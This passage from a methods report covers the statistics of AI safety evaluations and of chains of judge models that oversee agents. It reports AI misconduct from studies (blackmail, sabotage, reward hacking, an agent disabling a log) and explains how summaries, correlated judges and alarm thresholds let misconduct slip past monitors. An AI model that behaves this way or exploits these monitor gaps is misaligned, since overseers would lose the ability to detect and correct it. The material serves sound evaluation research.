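This complicates the replay of the Mythos 5 incident, because the researchers wrote the clarifications themselves. In one of the runs, Mythos 5 reasoned about contradictions in its summary. It may therefore have given the clarifications less weight than facts it found during the task. The four models in the blackmail experiment are older and much weaker than Mythos 5, which may behave differently. A tester could check this by letting the agent find the same facts in its tool results.

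Restarting a run from a saved state also requires a control. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) studies how phrasing influences agents in a social deduction game. The researchers ran 30 games, saved the state at the start of each game day, and replayed the day with one player's speeches rewritten. Because the model's output varies even at temperature 0, they also replayed each day twice without rewriting anything. All the replays reused the saved model calls up to the first rewritten speech, which kept earlier chance differences out of the comparison. In a safety test, the same design would show how much of a change in behaviour comes from an edit and how much comes from variation between reruns.

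### How many runs, and how many scenarios

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of sabotage when four frontier models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. What a result of zero means depends on the number of runs. If the runs are independent and none of n shows the behaviour, the 95% upper limit for its rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

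If an evaluation finds no cases in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%. With no cases in 300 runs it could be 1%, and with none in 3,000 runs it could be 0.1%. A company that expects its agent to perform a million tasks would have to do far more runs than it could afford in order to rule out a few dozen incidents.

Runs of the same scenario aren't independent draws from everything an agent might face. An agent that misbehaves in one run of a scenario is more likely to do so in another run of it. The intraclass correlation ρ, introduced earlier for repeated agent runs, measures how strong this tendency is. With n scenarios and m runs of each:

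effective number of runs = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 scenarios, 50 runs of each and ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 runs carry as much information as 1,000 / 10.8 ≈ 93 independent runs. The table shows other ways to divide 1,000 runs. The last column gives the standard error if the behaviour occurs in 10% of runs.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective number of runs | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
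| 20 | 50 | 93 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 208 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 357 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 556 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |

Adding runs to the same 20 scenarios soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 20 / 0.2 = 100. For a fully deterministic system, ρ is 1 and the effective number equals the number of scenarios.

If no run shows the behaviour, the tester can't estimate ρ, so it is safer to give a second upper limit based on the number of scenarios. Finding no cases in 20 scenarios is compatible with up to 14% of all such scenarios reliably triggering the behaviour (1 − 0.05^(1/20)), however many times the tester ran each one. In the hacking exercises, Opus 5.5 made no attempted delivery in 300 runs across 100 scenarios. The upper limit is 1% if each run counts separately, but 3% if only each scenario does.

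Even the wider limit applies only to scenarios of the kind tested. One automated procedure wrote all 100 exercises, so they may share features that a different author would have left out. New wordings of an old scenario are easier to write than new scenarios, and they provide more information than reruns if wording affects the agent. The committee that gave different recommendations for differently worded versions of one policy case would have given the same recommendation every time if only one version had been rerun.

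Rerunning a single scenario is better when that scenario is the concern, as it was after the incident. It also shows what happens if an attacker can keep trying.

### Fixed or varied conditions

*Stochastic CHAOS* makes the strongest case against deterministic testing. It argues that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare failures, because jailbreaks and other dangerous answers appear only when testers take many samples under many perturbations. This is plausible, because if a model has a 1% chance of complying with each of 1,000 harmful requests, testers who sample one answer to each will see about ten failures, while those who use greedy decoding may see none.

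But the comparison changes several things at once. A test with many samples and many wordings finds more failures than a single greedy run partly because it makes more attempts, so the comparison can't show that determinism itself hides failures. A fairer test would give the same number of differently worded requests to a greedy model and to a sampling one. Random sampling also doesn't always make a model look more dangerous. In Larsen's data, full compliance averaged over the four models was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the answers were less coherent.

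Greedy decoding can also overstate a risk. A model that complies with a request in 55% of sampled answers may comply every time under greedy decoding. The best settings for estimating a risk are therefore the ones users will have.

Determinism is still useful for investigating failures. *Stochastic CHAOS* accepts its value for debugging and audits, but notes that it also lets an attacker reuse a successful exploit more reliably. On a server with batch-invariant kernels, testers can get both varied runs and exact replay by sampling with a thousand different seeds and recording each one.

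Tool results are harder to hold constant than random seeds, because an agent that takes a new path makes calls that have no recorded result. *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of whether agents pursue hidden aims, uses GPT-4o to simulate the result of every tool call for all models. This avoids changes in live services, but the simulator can return different results for the same call in two runs, so testers should save the simulated results along with the agent's responses.

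### A reporting protocol

Before the test:

- Define the behaviour, including whether preparation and failed attempts count, and fix the decision rule.
- Record the settings in the checklist for exact replay, along with the scaffold and the limits on turns and context.
- Look for suitable scenarios and wordings with one set of runs, then measure the rate with new ones.
- Run a few scenarios several times to estimate ρ, and use the estimate to divide the budget between scenarios, wordings and reruns.

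During the test:

- For a chain of agents, treat one complete run of the chain as one observation, however many agents and messages it contains.
- Rerun some unchanged cases as a control for every comparison between two conditions.
- Keep the logs that the same checklist asks for, and try to replay every failure.
- Repeat part of the test with another scaffold and another wording of the instructions, and have a second judge score some of the transcripts.

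In the report:

- Give the number of scenarios, wordings and runs, and the number of cases in each scenario.
- State how many runs gave the agent an opportunity to misbehave and how many ended early because of a crash or a limit.
- Calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole scenarios. If there were no cases, give the upper limits based on runs and on scenarios.
- Report separately any rate that starts from the middle of a transcript, with an estimate of how often runs reach that point.
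- State how often the agent suspected a test or a simulation, but keep those runs in the main count. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend this because Mythos 5 also called real people simulated.
- Say whether the verdict changed with the wording, the scaffold or the judge.

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each, and the agent misbehaves three times in each of four scenarios and never in the others. The rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. Treating all the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.7% to 2.1%, but resampling whole scenarios widens it to about 0.3% to 2.4%. The report should also name the four scenarios, because the agent misbehaved in 30% of their runs.

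## Using chains of agents to oversee other agents

Agents can produce far more text than people can read, so other models often read it first. Suppose a coding agent works for several hours. A second agent summarises its transcript, and a judge scores the summary from 1 to 10 for signs of misconduct. If the score is above a threshold, a panel of models or a person decides whether to stop the agent. This pipeline may end in a committee, and it can vary between runs for the same reasons as the agent it oversees.

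Developers already test models with similar chains. In Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools, a target model acts in the scenario, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, a collaboration with UK AISI.

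### How a difference passes along the chain

Suppose the coding agent switched off a log during its work. In one run the summary includes "disabled logging to speed up the tests", and in another it includes "adjusted the logging settings". Both descriptions are true, but the judge gives the first summary a 7 and the second a 4. If the alarm threshold is 6, the case reaches a person only in the first run.

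Every link in the chain can damp a difference or amplify it:

- The summary removes most differences between runs, but the judge has nothing to check the remaining ones against.
- The judge turns a page of text into a number. Differently worded summaries often get the same score, which damps the difference.
- The alarm line removes all differences in score that don't cross it, but it turns a small difference near the line into opposite outcomes, much as a narrow margin between two tokens does.
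- A panel that votes damps errors that its members make independently. A panel that discusses the case can correct an error or adopt it.
- A person who returns to the original transcript can recover what the summary left out. A person who reads only the summary can't.

The nearest evidence on summarising comes from experiments by Shimao and colleagues on committees that discussed policy questions, not from deployed oversight. The chair had the task of drawing the arguments together, and its instructions often increased divergence. A summariser in a pipeline could have a smaller effect because it writes only once, whereas the chair took part in 20 rounds of discussion.

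The style of a summary can matter as well as its content. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked judges which of two answers was better, then changed the answers in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict. When they padded one answer or rewrote it in an emotional tone, on questions with a definite answer, the accuracy of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of the changed verdicts may have been justified, because the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear. When only the tone changed, some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so a second judge would often have reacted the same way as the first.

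### How consistent judges are

Language model judges have become much more consistent when they judge the same case repeatedly. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on a set of open-ended chat questions, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. Lukassen and colleagues gave five judges from 2026 the same prompts twice, and the judges repeated 91–98% of their verdicts on open-ended questions. For a choice between two answers, that is equivalent to giving the same verdict in all three runs for 86–97% of cases. The two studies used different questions, so they give only a rough idea of the improvement.

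Small differences between reruns can matter if the results are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, had GPT-4o Mini score the same answers ten times. The uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

#### The order of the items

The evidence on whether answer order affects verdicts is mixed. After subtracting the changes that occur on a plain rerun, Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for two older OpenAI models. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), published in November, reports that swapping two summaries changed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These judges were older,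 had to choose a winner even if the summaries were equally good, and may have changed some verdicts by chance.

Position bias also differs between models of similar age. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders in 795 comparisons, and it chose the second position in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position in both orders in only 106 comparisons, and it favored the second position less strongly.

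When a judge compares two items, its verdict is of little use if it depends on their order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with reference answers. When a verdict stayed the same after the items were swapped, the original verdict was right 60–69% of the time. When it changed, the original was right 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. An overseer that compares two items should therefore do so in both orders and pass the case on if the verdicts conflict. The problem doesn't arise in this form when a judge scores one transcript at a time.

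#### The wording of the rubric and the choice of judge

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much each part of the judging process contributes to the uncertainty of a safety score. Three judge models repeatedly rated 141 responses from a safety benchmark as safe or unsafe, under several wordings of the instructions.

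| Source of uncertainty in the average safety score | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge model | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the same wording | 12.4% |
| Wording by itself | Under 0.5% |
| Repeated runs | Under 0.5% |

Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on average because it could make one judge stricter and another more lenient. The wording therefore matters more for an operator with a single judge than the fifth row suggests. Variation between repeated runs also matters more when judging a single case, because it averages out over 141 responses.

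Agreement between different judges is moderate to good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1, while two different judges agreed 76% of the time. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), three judges assessed whether an automated auditor had found the same faults as human experts. Pairs of judges gave the same label 79–88% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67–0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

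A judge may also give no score. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 audit transcripts and GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. Most of those Opus 5 declined concerned cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the software treats a missing score as "no alarm", the oversight fails on the most dangerous subjects.

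### When one model probes and another scores

An automated audit adds a source of variation before the judge scores anything, because the auditor decides what situation the target faces. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with two auditors and two targets and changed only the material the auditor could consult. The table shows average scores for reward hacking (here, cheating on impossible coding tasks) on a scale of 1 to 10. Each average covers 18 to 20 audits, scored by a panel of three judges.

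| Auditor | Target | No extra material | A real code base | Transcripts of the target on a related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5, the target, could therefore appear almost harmless or extremely prone to cheating. Most of the rise in the last column came from the abstract of the related test, which the auditors received with the transcripts. Scores rose nearly as much when they received only the abstract. The abstract probably gave them a better idea of how to provoke cheating, so adding it isn't strictly a perturbation. But someone who reads only the final score would attribute the rise to the target.

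Scores also varied a lot between audits. For Grok 4.5 paired with DeepSeek V4 Flash without extra material, the confidence interval of 2.8 to 4.9 implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Some of this variation came from disagreement between the judges, whose Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.63 to 0.75. When Slater and colleagues used a different description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores.

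*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) separated the roles more systematically. The study used SimpleAudit, a tool similar to Petri, with eight Norwegian safety scenarios and varied the auditor, the target and the judge. It measured each role's effect with partial η², the share of variance the role explains once the effects of the other two are set aside. The target had the largest effect, at 0.52, followed by the auditor at 0.28 and the judge at 0.25. The targets included versions whose refusals the researchers had removed, so the target's share would probably be smaller among models that are more alike.

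A strict judge lowers the scores of all targets, so much of its effect cancels out when a tester compares two of them, but the auditor's effect doesn't. When GPT-5 was the auditor, it pushed even the safe models towards failure, and the differences between them almost disappeared. The judge's ability matters too. A judge with 4 billion parameters gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as severe failures. The figure was about 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, and 4% when GPT-5 judged the cases again.

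Gautam and colleagues report that a safe model's score from one run typically differed by 8.3 points from its ten-run average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that averaging nine runs reduced the gap to 0.9. The 0.9 figure understates the error, because the nine runs are part of the ten-run average they are compared with. If errors are independent, the average of nine runs would typically be about 2.9 points from the true value.

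### An alarm line and a panel from one model family

Suppose a judge scores a harmless case whose true score is 0.5 below the alarm threshold, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single score raises a false alarm if it is more than one standard deviation too high, which happens 16% of the time.

The operator can average several readings. For N readings whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average has this standard deviation:

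standard deviation of the average = 0.5 × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

With five independent readings, the standard deviation is 0.22, so the alarm line is 2.24 standard deviations away and false alarms occur about 1% of the time. If the readings have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.39, the alarm line is only 1.29 standard deviations away, and the false-alarm rate is about 10%.

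| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent readings | False alarms with the average of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 9.8% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 15.4% |

A harmful case with a true score 0.5 above the line would escape at the same rates. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of readings would leave a false-alarm rate of 8%. Distance from the line reduces errors much more, since a case 1.5 below it causes a false alarm in only 0.13% of single readings.

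The last two rows of the table are realistic when every member of the panel is the same model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times on a difficult set of paired answers. The correlation between errors was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, the majority of five readings was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one reading. These correlations are for right and wrong verdicts, not scores on a scale, so they are only a guide to the alarm example.

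A panel of models from one family may therefore be unanimous because its members share a mistake. Mixing families doesn't guarantee independence. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. Operators can estimate the correlation between errors by having the panel score cases with known correct classifications.

A judge's scores can be highly reliable across reruns and still share a mistake. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had a reliability of 0.75 for a single reading and 0.94 for the average of five. Another five readings would therefore give nearly the same average, but both averages would include any bias present in every reading.

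Using the same model in several roles may cause a similar problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the auditor and the judge. A model that doesn't recognise some kind of misconduct may fail to test for it as an auditor and then fail to notice it as a judge.

### Whether a judge's preferences spread

In some systems, agents change how they work in response to one another's evaluations, so a judge's preferences could spread through the group. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) tested this with three copies of a DeepSeek chat model. Each copy could answer a task using five methods, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence, and a weight for each method determined how often the copy used it. In every round, each copy answered a task using two of the methods, and another copy chose the better answer. The program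 then raised the winning method's weight by 8% and lowered the losing method's weight by 4%.

After 20 rounds, Liu calculated a contagion coefficient:

contagion coefficient = size of the change in the weights / size of the original weights

For the six pairings of a judge and an agent, the average coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Liu then let the copies judge one another in a chain and multiplied the coefficients of its three links, which gave 0.0126 on average over four runs. The coefficient measures how far the weights moved, not whether they moved towards the first judge's preference, and multiplying three numbers well below one always gives a small result, so the low average does not establish strong damping.

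When all three copies judged one another, their weights became slightly more concentrated, which Liu calls a cascade. Entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, fell by 0.9–1.6% in a single run. The weights started out perfectly even, so any change would have lowered it. Liu acknowledges that any positive coefficients satisfy the mathematical criterion for a cascade in such a group, so meeting it doesn't establish that a cascade occurred.

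In the most informative test, Liu replaced the judges with coin flips and reported two comparisons. In one, the average coefficient was 0.202 with real judges and 0.134 with coin flips. In the other, it was 0.149 with real judges and 0.169 with coin flips. Neither difference was statistically significant, so much of the apparent contagion may be random drift in the weights.

A majority vote of three judges reduced the coefficient by 69% on average, but Liu did not compare these committees with coin flips. The experiment measured preferences for an answering style, not verdicts about safety. A judge that only scores finished transcripts can't influence the agent in this way.

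### When overseers discuss a case

Discussion can expose a judge's mistake. If one judge overlooks the disabled log and another quotes the command that disabled it, the first can check the transcript and change its score. Yang and colleagues let pairs of judges discuss their verdicts for up to three rounds. Discussion raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1 by 24 percentage points to 89.7%, about the same as the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored on its own. Pairs of strong judges, or of judges from the same family, gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

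Even these gains are uncertain, because the program didn't save the judges' full answers. When it couldn't extract a verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. Some of the improvement could therefore come from answers that the program could read only in later rounds. Yang and colleagues treat the result mainly as an argument for better logs.

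Discussion can also spread a mistake. If every panel member reads only the same faulty summary, as in the shared exposure that Yu and colleagues tested, none of them has a correct version to compare it with. The others can also adopt an early speaker's error. The policy committees were often less stable after discussion than when their agents judged alone. In oversight, however, a transcript often contains facts that can settle a disagreement, so a panel that checks them might be more stable.

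Overseers can get some of the benefit at less risk if each reads the original transcript and records a verdict before seeing the others'. The operator can then compare the first votes with the final ones to see what the discussion changed.

The order of arguments still matters when a person is at the end of the chain. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges read debates between a correct and an incorrect side. They chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. An operator could show the arguments to two people in opposite orders and look more closely when they disagree.

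### What an auditor should keep and rerun

To find out where a verdict came from, an auditor needs the output of every link, not just the final decision. The records should include:

- the overseen agent's full transcript and every summary of it
- the rubric, and the version and settings of each model
- each judge's complete answer and the score that the program extracted from it
- refusals, ties and unreadable answers, with the rule for handling them
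- each panel member's first verdict, the discussion and the final vote
- for an automated audit, the scenarios, the limit on turns, and all instructions and documents that the auditor received

With these records, the auditor can rerun one link while keeping the earlier ones fixed. Suppose a judge's scores for the same summary have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the standard deviation rises to 0.5 when the auditor has a new summary written before each reading. If the two sources of variation are independent, differences between summaries account for 0.5² − 0.3² = 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25, or 64%. More readings of one summary would never reveal that part. To reduce it, the operator would have to average over several summaries or give the judge the full transcript.

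The auditor should also reword the rubric and use a different judge. In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Some of the reruns should cover cases that raised no alarm, because an auditor who rechecks only alarms can find the false ones but not misconduct that the chain missed. Mixing in known cases of misconduct gives a direct estimate of how often the chain misses it.

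One persuasive transcript is weak evidence that a verdict is sound. Suppose a panel approves an agent's conduct under 12 wordings of a case and condemns it under 8. Each of the 20 discussions may contain sensible arguments for its own conclusion, and someone who reads only one can't tell that others ended differently. Shimao and colleagues make the same point about their policy committees, in which formatting changes alone made discussions of the health scenario diverge. A transcript is much stronger evidence of what an agent did. If the tool records show that the agent switched off a log, one run is enough to establish that this can happen.
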